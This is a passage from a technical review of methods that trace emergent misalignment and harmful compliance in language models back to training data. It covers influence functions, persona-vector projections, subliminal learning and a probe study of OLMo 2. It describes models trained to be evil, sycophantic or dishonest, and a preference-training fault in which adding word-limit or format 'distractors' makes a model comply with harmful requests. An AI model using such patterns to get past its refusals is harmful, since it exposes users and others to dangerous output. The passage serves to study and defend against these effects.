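A simpler explanation is that the ranking filtered out secure code, which made up half of the full dataset. Benign examples suppress emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixture before misalignment appeared. A ranking that only placed insecure examples above secure ones would make the selected subset almost entirely insecure, and the evil score would probably rise even if every insecure example were equally harmful. Showing that a few examples dominate would require comparing the selected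 subset with a random sample of the same size from the insecure half.

The score near 1 might also understate how much the full dataset changed the model. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even after training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. When the researchers added a system prompt that resembled the coding data, misaligned answers appeared, and they became more common as the share of insecure code grew. An evaluation without such prompts can miss this kind of misalignment, and so can any attribution based on that evaluation.

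### A harder test with only bad data

Because half the data is benign, a ranking can do well throughout the comparison just by separating good answers from bad ones. Paulo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Concept Influence, avoided this shortcut by training OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of career advice that were all wrong or unsafe. They used ordinary influence functions to find which pieces did the most damage, and repeated each data removal with 12 combinations of random seeds and data order.

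The full dataset gave a misalignment rate of about 45%, and removing a random 20% of it barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Bad examples therefore differ in how much they contribute to misalignment, which the insecure-code result could not establish. WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, was much less useful for choosing which examples to remove. In a half-benign version of the dataset, it identified the bad advice almost perfectly and was a far more effective filter, though Paulo and colleagues still judged influence to be better.

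The five-point reduction is small because the bad advice was highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of it produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Konz and colleagues preferred a similar explanation for snakes, that many examples can have the same effect. Removal looks more effective on the half-benign datasets because, with a good ranking, nearly all the harmful examples can be removed before the data runs out.

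Paulo and colleagues also used a better text-based target than the one Kowal and colleagues compared against. They sampled ten answers to each question and weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by how much more misaligned it was than the average for that question:

∇φ = Σ_i (m_i − m̄) ∇ log p(y_i | q)

Here q is the question, y_i is one of the ten answers, m_i is its misalignment score and m̄ is the average of the ten scores. The sum is over the answers to one question, and the full target adds these sums across all questions. The weights for each question sum to zero, so anything that contributes equally to all ten gradients cancels out. For example, if every answer is in English and offers advice about a neighbour, those features have little effect on the target.

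A persona vector contains a similar contrast, since it is computed by subtracting the activations of harmless answers from those of evil ones. The ordinary influence functions in the Concept Influence study lack this contrast because they average the gradients of the most evil answers, including whatever those answers share with harmless ones. Some of Concept Influence's advantage may therefore come from the contrast rather than from using the model's internal representation of a concept. Comparing Concept Influence with the weighted target on the same data would show how much.

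The weighted target needs a judge and a set of sampled answers, but it doesn't require a persona vector or a choice of layer. It also depends directly on the model's output, so it includes changes in the late layers.

### Grouping the training data by feature

A list of influential examples can be hard to interpret because the reader has to guess what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder to group the training data by feature. An example belongs to a feature's group if the feature's activation on it exceeds 0.1, and one example can belong to many groups. They then added up the influence of the examples in each group to score the theme those examples share.

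The autoencoder was trained on layer 20 of a model they call Gemma-3-9B, not on Qwen, the model they were explaining. They probably mean Gemma 2 9B, for which Vetter and colleagues used an autoencoder at the same layer. The groups are therefore a convenient way to sort documents by subject, but they are not evidence of which concepts Qwen uses.

With this grouping, the top themes for the revenge query were law, tax and cooking under ordinary influence, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence. Nearly all the influence of the groups on the Concept Influence list came from the misaligned half of the data.

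Kowal and colleagues attribute the first list to incidental wording in the reply. That explains the legal terms, but the reply doesn't contain anything about tax or food. Those themes may reflect a stylistic feature that the examples share with the reply, or they may be noise.

They also report that the top theme under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top theme under ordinary influence. This ratio has no clear meaning because the scores have different units. The share of influence that comes from misaligned examples is a better measure.

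Training data whose themes fit a misaligned behaviour may not be its cause. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably misalign it, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the examples, or something about machine-written text, evidently mattered as well as the subject.

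For this reason, the retraining test on the groups is more informative than the themes. Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups in order of influence until a chosen share of the opinions dataset was gone, then retrained the model. When Concept Influence had ranked the groups, removing the top ones lowered the evil score more, and removing the bottom ones raised it more.

The gap was widest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. The groups were large and overlapping, and the top fifth of them under Concept Influence covered about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% under ordinary influence. Concept Influence became clearly better at picking out misaligned examples only after about half the data had been removed. Beyond that point, any method has less room to beat a random ranking, because only half the examples are misaligned. When 80% of the data is removed,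 62.5% of the removed examples are misaligned under a perfect ranking and 50% under a random one. A developer who wanted to delete a few per cent of a dataset would learn little from this test, which also covers only one model, one dataset and one trait.

### One definition of evil

In these experiments, "evil" means what a judge model scores as evil. Those scores help to select the answers that form the persona vector, to choose the replies on which Kowal and colleagues measure influence, and to grade the retrained models. Pipelines of this kind often derive everything from a single text. In *PERSONA* (2026), for example, the contrasting prompts, the evaluation questions and the scoring rubric all come from one description of a trait.

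The removal test is still not circular. The judge grades the retrained model's written replies without access to its activations, so the vector could have failed to predict the grades. But the shared definition may favour Concept Influence over ordinary influence. Concept Influence's target contains information about what the judge counts as evil and as harmless, while ordinary influence uses the definition only through the few replies the judge ranked highest. If the rubric gave higher scores to exaggerated villainy than to subtly dangerous advice, the vector could reflect the same bias, and the final grades would then favour Concept Influence.

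Judges are also a source of error. In *Position* (2026), a paper on the standards of evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different thresholds, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and about 5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Kowal and colleagues used one judge throughout, which makes their models comparable with each other, but a low score such as 1 or 10 could still reflect general disruption from fine-tuning rather than malice.

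A single vector may also fit some kinds of misalignment better than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model's activations raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

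Li, Dai and colleagues also found that emergently misaligned models gave more evil answers to questions that resembled their training data, while models instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Persona vectors come from instructed models, so they may capture a different state from the one that fine-tuning produces. The removal results are some evidence against this worry, since the instructed vector helped find harmful code examples in Qwen. But half of every dataset Kowal and colleagues used was benign, so the vector did not have to match the misalignment exactly, only to point more towards the bad half than the good half.

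## Projection shortcuts: scoring documents by their activations

Concept Influence needs the gradient of every training example, so it takes as long to compute as ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues also tested two scores that need no gradients and are much faster to compute. Each projects the model's activations on the training text, taken at one layer, onto the persona vector. Both scores work on the original model, so a developer could use them to screen a dataset before fine-tuning on it. But they leave out most of what connects a document to the effect of training on it.

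### Persona vectors and projection difference

The shortcuts come from *Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, which also supplied the direction for Concept Influence. To find a trait's vector, researchers write pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), with one prompt encouraging the trait and the other encouraging its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both prompts, and the judge model filters the answers as described earlier. *Persona Matters*, which follows this method, sets the filtering threshold at 50 out of 100.

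*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism in Qwen2.5-7B and computes the vector as

v = (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} (P_i − N_i)

P_i is the average activation over the tokens of the altruistic answer in pair i, and N_i is the same average for the opposite answer. S contains the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 for altruism and the other scored below 50. Both answers respond to the same question, so subtracting one average from the other removes much of the topic's contribution.

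*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' finding that the distance fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows. A developer who could predict that movement from the data could therefore predict the trait, and Chen and colleagues proposed projecting the training data onto the vector to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning.

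Their score for one training example is called projection difference. Suppose the example has a prompt q and a training answer y. The model first writes its own answer, y′, to the same prompt. The score is

vᵀ[a(q, y) − a(q, y′)]

where a(q, y) is the activation vector for answer y following prompt q. If a diabetic asks about skipping insulin, the original model will probably warn against it. A training answer that recommends skipping every third dose should have a larger "evil" projection than the warning, so the example gets a positive score.

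The vector filter is simpler still. It omits the model's own answer and uses only vᵀa(q, y).

### From the influence formula to a projection

Kowal and colleagues derive both scores from Concept Influence and describe them as first-order approximations to it. The derivation starts from the influence of a training document z on the concept score f_v, measured on a test input x:

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

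They begin by replacing the Hessian H with the identity matrix, which gives

I_v(z) ≈ −∇f_v(x)ᵀ ∇L(z)

The simplified score estimates the immediate effect of one training step on z, without accounting for how the rest of the dataset would counteract or reinforce that step. One step of plain gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η∇L(z), so the concept score changes by about −η∇f_v(x)ᵀ∇L(z), which is η times the formula above.

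The importance of the curvature correction seems to depend on the setting. In the clothing-image experiment described earlier, removing it produced an almost unrelated ranking. But when Paulo and colleagues filtered three datasets of bad advice, EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, which omits the correction. In fine-tuning experiments like theirs, lacking this correction is probably not the shortcuts' main weakness.

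The derivation continues by separating the weights from the activations. Let J_test be the earlier table J(x), which links activations to weights, for the test input, and let J_train be the same table for the training document, so that ∇f_v(x) = J_testᵀv. For the weights up to layer ℓ, the only ones that affect f_v, the training gradient is J_trainᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL(z) records how the loss on z responds to each activation. Substituting both expressions gives

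I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL(z) = −vᵀ M ∇ₐL(z)

No further information has been lost at this point. The matrix M = J_test J_trainᵀ converts a push on the training document's activations into the resulting change in the test input's activations. It therefore describes how learning from one text transfers to another.

A single linear layer shows what M contains. Suppose the layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W to produce the activations. As *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes, the gradient for such a layer is the product of the gradient at its output and the activations at its input. Multiplying the test gradient by the training gradient then gives

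I_v(z) ≈ −(h_testᵀh_train) · vᵀ∇ₐL(z)

M is the identity matrix multiplied by h_testᵀh_train, the similarity between the two inputs. If two documents push equally hard towards cruelty but their inputs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the test input, the first has nine times the influence of the second. If the similarity is negative, training on the document moves the test input's activations in the opposite direction. In a deeper network, M can also turn a push along one direction on the training text into movement along another on the test text.

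Kowal and colleagues avoid computing the Jacobians by setting M = I:

I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ∇ₐL(z)

The formula no longer includes the test input, so it scores every document as if what the model learns from it transferred fully, and in the same direction, to every situation. This is a serious limitation for research on emergent misalignment, which tries to explain why training on faulty code changes a model's answers to questions about people. A score without M cannot distinguish faulty code that has this effect from equally faulty code that only makes the model a worse programmer.

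Projection difference has the right sign because two sign errors cancel. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it tends to move activations along −∇ₐL, not ∇ₐL. Kowal and colleagues omit this minus sign from their concept formula. They then replace ∇ₐL with an activation difference that points towards the training answer, although ∇ₐL points towards higher loss.

With the sign restored, the replacement is

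−∇ₐL(z) ∝ a(q, y) − a(q, y′)

The idea is that a model that now writes y′ must become more like one that writes y, so its activations should move from those of y′ towards those of y. This would be exact if training penalised half the squared distance between the model's activations and those of the training answer, but a language model's loss instead penalises assigning low probability to the training tokens. The gradient gives the change in activations that would make the training text more likely, while a(q, y) describes the model's state when it reads that text. The two can differ because a model can represent a text's meaning well and still need to change in some unrelated way to predict its next token.

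Multiplying by vᵀ gives projection difference. Removing a(q, y′) then gives the vector filter, which saves the time needed to generate the model's own answer but no longer compares the training answer with it. Suppose the training answer to a question about a murder has an evil projection of 5, and so does the model's own answer. For a recipe question, the training answer has a projection of 2 and the model's own answer has −1. Projection difference scores the murder example 0 and the recipe example 3. The vector filter scores them 5 and 2, so it ranks the murder example first even though it would teach the model nothing new.

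The result is a "first-order approximation" only in a loose sense. The error of a first-order approximation normally shrinks as some quantity becomes small. This is true of the influence formula itself, which considers a very small change in a document's weight, but there is no such guarantee for setting M to the identity or replacing a gradient with an activation difference. The derivation shows what the shortcuts have in common with Concept Influence, but only experiments can show whether they give similar rankings.

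### Speed and agreement

Kowal and colleagues timed all the methods on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset.

| Method | Score of a training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | Influence on the text of a reply | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | −∇f_v(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | vᵀ[a(q, y) − a(q, y′)] | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | vᵀa(q, y) | 57 seconds |

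At these rates, scoring a million similar examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter, 39 hours with projection difference and nearly two weeks with Concept Influence. The actual gap between the projection methods and Concept Influence is larger, because the times for the gradient methods exclude estimating and inverting the Hessian. Projection difference spends most of its extra time generating the model's own answers.

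The rankings fall into two overlapping groups. The vector filter, projection difference and Concept Influence all use the persona vector, and their scores generally correlate more strongly with one another than the first two methods' scores do with ordinary influence. Concept Influence also correlates moderately with ordinary influence on most datasets, presumably because both use gradients and the same Hessian. Kowal and colleagues conclude that methods using the vector find similar examples whether or not they use gradients.

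This agreement is only weak evidence that the shortcuts are accurate, and retraining is a better test, because errors in that vector affect every method that uses it.

### When the shortcuts find harmful data

In the filter-and-retrain tests on emergent misalignment, the shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the evaluation. For the evil trait in Qwen, they outperformed ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets. The misaligned answers in these datasets are openly harmful, so they contain a signal that an evil vector can detect.

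The shortcuts did much worse on school mathematics. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. Projection difference worked in some of those cases, but it was less reliable than the influence-based methods. An answer that doubles 48 instead of halving it contains no obvious malice. If training on many such answers makes a model more malicious, part of the reason must be how the model generalises from them, which the shortcuts leave out when they set M to the identity.

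Subtracting the model's own answer seems to help when the trait is already common in the model. Projection difference beat Concept Influence on two of the datasets for sycophancy in Qwen. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, and subtracting its own answer helps identify the examples that would make it more sycophantic. But the vector filter, which subtracts nothing, did well for sycophancy in Llama, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

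Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that people wrote and annotated. About 2–3% of the data is toxic. They fine-tuned a model on the English conversations, then repeated the training on only the examples each method ranked least evil.

The researchers used Qwen2-7B-Base. A figure caption in the paper and a summary on the website of FAR.AI, where most of them work, list the model as Qwen2.5-7B, but the researchers explain in the main text that they avoided that model because it already followed instructions well before fine-tuning.

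| Training data | Evil score | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All the conversations | about 2.3 | 67 |
| 5% chosen by the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions over several turns of conversation. Training on a twentieth of the data raised the model's MT-Bench score as much as training on all of it, and avoided most of the rise in the evil score. No other method or amount of data did better. With very small amounts of data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence, but the difference was within the margin of error. It did better than ordinary influence when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data.

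The result is encouraging for data selection but is weaker evidence about attribution. The evil score tended to rise with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on less, and the fair comparison is with a random 5%. The difference is only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the 5% result is the best of many combinations of method and dataset size. Even if the ranking caused all of the improvement, this is an easy case for a projection, because toxic conversations usually contain the toxicity that a model learns from them.

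### Data that teaches more than it contains

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested persona vectors on data with no openly harmful content. They wrote wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and sorted the answers in each subject into five levels of wrongness. Training Qwen3.6-27B on the mathematics answers caused it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 4% and more than 60% of the time. The rate was higher for training answers at higher levels of wrongness.

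They then projected all 20 datasets on eight persona vectors using an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with wrongness in every subject, with a median rank correlation of 0.80 for dishonesty. This suggests that the earlier failure on school mathematics may have come partly from choosing the wrong trait, since arithmetic mistakes may look more like dishonesty than evil.

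The projections were harder to compare between subjects. For example, sports answers had negative dishonesty scores at every level of wrongness. Across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty projection had almost no correlation with how much misalignment the data caused (0.05), while overconfidence reached 0.55 and machiavellianism 0.78. A developer could therefore use a dishonesty vector to rank versions of one dataset, but could not set one threshold for every dataset. The developer would also need the results of training to know that machiavellianism had the highest correlation.

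A second experiment separated the content of the data from its effect more carefully. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B already believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and produced two sets of answers asserting the same falsehood about each. They told the model writing the first set to be incorrect and never admit it, and for the second set they described a world where the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, leaving only ordinary questions and answers.

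The answers from the model told to be incorrect caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Ordinary content filters flagged few of the false-fact examples for the seven facts that the researchers screened. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%. The same judge flagged 95.5% of a dataset of bad medical advice.

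Both sets of false answers had higher projections than matched true answers on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The original model had learned the true facts, so its own answers would probably have resembled the true ones, and this comparison is therefore close to projection difference. But the two false sets had similar projections, which made it impossible to tell from them which set would cause more misalignment. On three of the seven facts, the evil projection was higher for the set that caused less misalignment, and the same was true of callousness. Only sycophancy was consistently higher for the set that caused more, and the researchers suspect that this reflects the compliant tone of answers written under orders.

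The amount of misalignment depended more on how strongly the fine-tuned model still represented the true fact as true, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured with a probe. Among the models trained on answers written under orders, this measure had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment, excluding one exceptional fact about Pluto. It can't be read from the original model's activations, because it depends on how training changes the model.

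In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. For example, a "teacher" model that has been made to prefer owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" that starts as a copy of the original model begins to prefer owls after training on those lists. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked for the preference in the lists before training a student on them. They had steered the teachers with a vector for the animal, so they knew which direction to look for.

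The original model's activations on these lists, compared with its activations on ordinary number lists, showed no trace of the animal. The average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations did align with the steering vector, clearly in Gemma 2B and more weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. Projection difference replaces this gradient, ∇ₐL, with activations, so for steered teachers it discards the only signal of the preference that Hadley and Gultepe found.

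Keeping the gradient would not always expose a teacher's preference. When the preference came from a system prompt rather than a vector, neither activations nor gradients revealed it, even though Llama students trained on the teacher's lists named the target animal almost every time. Researchers disagree about how these students change internally. Hadley and Gultepe found little movement along the animal's vector, while *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that training on lists from prompted teachers does give students a direction closely aligned with the teacher's trait vector.

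Some evidence suggests that activations contain more information than this. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over a dataset it had not been trained on, then added the average to its activations while it answered questions. They compared the resulting preferences with those of a model trained on the dataset, which never mentioned the preferred item.

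| Preference in Qwen3-14B | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first three predictions have the right direction, though the one for Reagan is far too small, and the prediction for New York has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also selected the best result from a range of strengths for the added vector, which a developer could not do without knowing the outcome. Their method predicts the effect of a whole dataset and does not yet identify individual examples.

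Even perfect detection of harmful content would not solve the problem of choosing which documents to remove. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for influence scores, yet influence scores were at least as good for choosing what to remove. Conversely, Sindlinger and colleagues found that examples with high influence on a grammatical construction or fact do not always contain it. A projection on a persona vector measures how strongly a document expresses a trait, as the original model represents it. This is a useful guide to what the document teaches when a model learns the trait by imitation, but not when the trait emerges from something else in the data.

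### STRIDE: activations with a loss target

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) also estimates influence from activations, but its target is the loss on a test example, which is a token-likelihood target rather than a concept target. It is also meant to estimate the effect of training on a document instead of measuring the document's content.

STRIDE divides the training data into many overlapping random subsets. For each subset k, it learns a small "steering operator" that changes the model's predictions as training on that subset might. The original model stays frozen, and the operator adjusts the scores it gives to possible next tokens:

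õ_k(x) = o(x) + B(h(x)) a_k

Here o(x) is the original set of scores, h(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer, B is a small network shared by all the operators, and a_k is a matrix specific to subset k. Training rewards an operator for improving predictions on its own subset and penalises it for changing predictions elsewhere. A further penalty encourages the effects of different subsets to be additive.

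To explain the loss on a new example, STRIDE applies every operator and records how much each changes that loss. It then looks for a small set of training documents whose individual influences would account for all the changes. With 1,000 subsets, this is possible even for a training set of about 11.4 million documents, if only around 50 matter. That assumption would be a poor fit for redundant data such as the bad career advice.

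Dagli and colleagues checked the scores against the measured effects of 256 subsets of pretraining data, using models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was low, between 0.158 and 0.179, but higher than for any other method they tested. The next best method, AirRep, reached between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model, and they estimated that AirRep would take 116 hours on the same model.

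STRIDE cannot target a concept in its present form. Its operators use the activations to adjust the output but leave the activations unchanged, so a concept score computed from those activations would be the same under every operator. A version for concepts would need operators that change the activations as training on each subset would.

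## Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to its preference data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a fault that had appeared by accident in OLMo 2 7B. Most of the misbehaviour in the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, came from bad data that researchers had written to cause it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had released OLMo 2 7B along with its training data and copies of the model saved between the stages of training. One of those stages made the model comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused.

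### Preference training

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected.

The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. In the best solution to that problem, the reward for response y to prompt x is

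r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the language model on the pairs themselves, using the loss

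L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)])

where y⁺ is the accepted response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. One step of gradient descent on a pair moves the weights along

w [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The factor w is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. At the start of training, π equals π_ref and w is β/2 for every pair. As with the weighted target of Paulo and colleagues, anything common to the two responses' gradients cancels out, so the model learns from the difference between the responses.

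### The behaviour that DPO introduced

OLMo 2's preference data consisted of about 378,000 pairs of answers. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted response, and Ai2 picked the rejected one at random from the rest. The outside models listed in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) range from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, to GPT-4o. Models this different probably refuse different requests, so many pairs could contain one refusal and one compliant answer.

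Xiao and Aranguri noticed the behaviour while looking at LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of its prompts combine a harmful request with a harmless instruction about length, tone or format, which Xiao and Aranguri call a distractor. They selected 120 such prompts, sampled 100 responses to each and had GPT-5-mini score them for harm. Harmful responses became much more common after DPO, but only when the distractor was present. In one published example, the DPO model complied 95% of the time when the request came with a word limit and never without it, while the SFT model always refused. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 and also appeared with more naturally worded prompts.

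### Behaviour vectors and datapoint vectors

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri represented both the behaviour and the training data as differences between activations. They generated 8,000 harmful requests with Grok 4, another language model, and added between one and three distractors to each. They kept the 150 requests for which only the combination of DPO model and distractor produced any harmful responses. For each of these, they took one response from the DPO model and one from the SFT model, and ran both through the SFT model. Averaging the differences gives the behaviour vector:

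b = (1/150) Σ_j [a(q_j, y_j^DPO) − a(q_j, y_j^SFT)]

where a(q, y) is the SFT model's average activation over the tokens of response y to prompt q. Using a single model for both means that the vector describes a difference between two texts, not a difference between two networks' internal axes.

For training pair i, the datapoint vector is the accepted response's activations minus those of the rejected response, again in the SFT model:

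d_i = a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between b and d_i. Xiao and Aranguri call b a probe, although it is an average difference, like a persona vector, and not a trained classifier.

The score closely resembles projection difference but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own answer. This suits DPO, because the training step also depends on the difference between the accepted and rejected responses. But the score has the same weaknesses as projection difference, and because it uses cosine similarity, it also ignores the length of d_i. Two nearly identical responses can therefore get a high score if their small difference points along b, even though training on them would change the model very little.

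Before ranking the data, Xiao and Aranguri checked that the vector could cause the behaviour. Adding it to the SFT model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests when a distractor was present, but hardly affected its responses otherwise. They tried layers 16 to 26 and used layer 20, one of the two most effective. They chose the layer using the same 120 prompts they later used to evaluate the retrained models, so those prompts were not entirely held out.

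The highest-scoring pairs were mostly requests for crude or sexual comic writing, often with detailed style instructions, in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse. In one of them, the accepted response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which suggests that the ranking depends more on compliance and refusal than on harm. The definition of b would predict this. Both responses in each difference follow the same prompt, including the distractor, so the subtraction removes much of what is specific to the distractor. The ranking can therefore find pairs that reward compliance without explaining why the model complies only when a distractor is present.

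### Changing the data and retraining

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the preference data in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT model each time.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four chosen models | 84% |

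The removal result is the clearest evidence that the ranking found some of the pairs that caused the behaviour. The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the data, and removing them left scores for mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval) about the same. More than a third of the behaviour remained, so either other pairs also supported it or the ranking missed some important ones. The method may also be less useful elsewhere, since *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that filtering OLMo 3's SFT data, including with variants of this method, often did worse than removing data at random.

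Swapping the labels should have a larger effect than removal. The initial training step on a swapped pair is the opposite of the original step, so swapping removes the pair's contribution and adds an equal one in the opposite direction. This should roughly double the effect, although the reduction cannot exceed 100%. Xiao and Aranguri take the result as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabeled. But reversing 30,000 such labels also trains the model to refuse, which might reduce harmful compliance even if the original pairs had not caused it. The swap slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both removal and swapping slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more in general.

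The 84% result isn't directly comparable with the other two because it probably involved removing much more data. If all 20 models had supplied equal numbers of responses, about 37% of the pairs would contain at least one response from the four models. Xiao and Aranguri chose the models by the share of each one's accepted responses that fell in the top 3,000 pairs. They did this with four different rankings and got four different sets. The 84% figure is the best of the four results, and it came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. Because the sets differ, it is risky to blame any particular model.

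### Comparison with a judge and with gradients

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with a language-model judge and a gradient-based method. For the judge, they had GPT-5-mini score both responses in each pair for toxicity, then ranked the pairs by the difference in scores. Asking the judge to also consider instruction following, to account for the distractor, did not help.

The gradient-based method was *LESS* (2024), which selects instruction-tuning data whose gradients best match those of a target task. In its original tests, training on the top-ranked 5% of the data often gave better results than training on all of it. Xiao and Aranguri adapted it to DPO by training LoRA matrices on a random 5% of the pairs. They turned the same 150 prompts into preference pairs with the harmful response accepted, and ranked the training pairs by how well their gradients matched those of the new pairs.

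This comparison is fairer to token-likelihood targets than the main one in the Concept Influence study, because here both targets contrast harmful responses with harmless ones. But LESS also compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and uses matrices trained on only a small part of the data, so its lower performance could come from these approximations rather than the choice of target.

The probe gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the judge and LESS both did better at the smallest removal size, 3,000 pairs. A developer who could review only a few thousand examples would therefore have done better with either of those methods. The probe may give its highest scores to the pairs with the starkest contrast between compliance and refusal, and these may not be the pairs that most affect how the model responds to ordinary harmful requests.

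Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on an H100, a processor for training AI models, and cost around $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, while the judge cost $500. These figures exclude building the probe, for which Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses from each model to each of the 8,000 requests, both with and without a distractor. GPT-5-mini also scored these 3.2 million responses. The judge scored only about 756,000 responses to rank the training data, so at the same price per response, scoring the 3.2 million would have cost roughly $2,100. The judge didn't need this preparation, but LESS did because it used the same 150 prompts as the probe.

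The probe becomes less expensive than the judge if a developer already has examples of the behaviour or wants to study several behaviours. The datapoint vectors do not depend on the behaviour, so developers can compute them once and compare them with any number of behaviour vectors.

### Looking for behaviours without naming them

The ranking works only after someone has noticed a behaviour and collected examples of it. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to discover behaviours by comparing many prompts with many training pairs at once. For each prompt in a random sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, they computed a difference vector from the DPO and SFT models' responses. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each of these vectors and the datapoint vectors of a random sample of preference pairs.

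The result is a large table with a row for each prompt and a column for each training pair. Ward's method, a standard clustering algorithm, reorders the rows and columns so that similar ones are next to each other. It starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that least increase the variation within groups when combined. A block of high similarities then suggests a change in behaviour and the training pairs that could have caused it.

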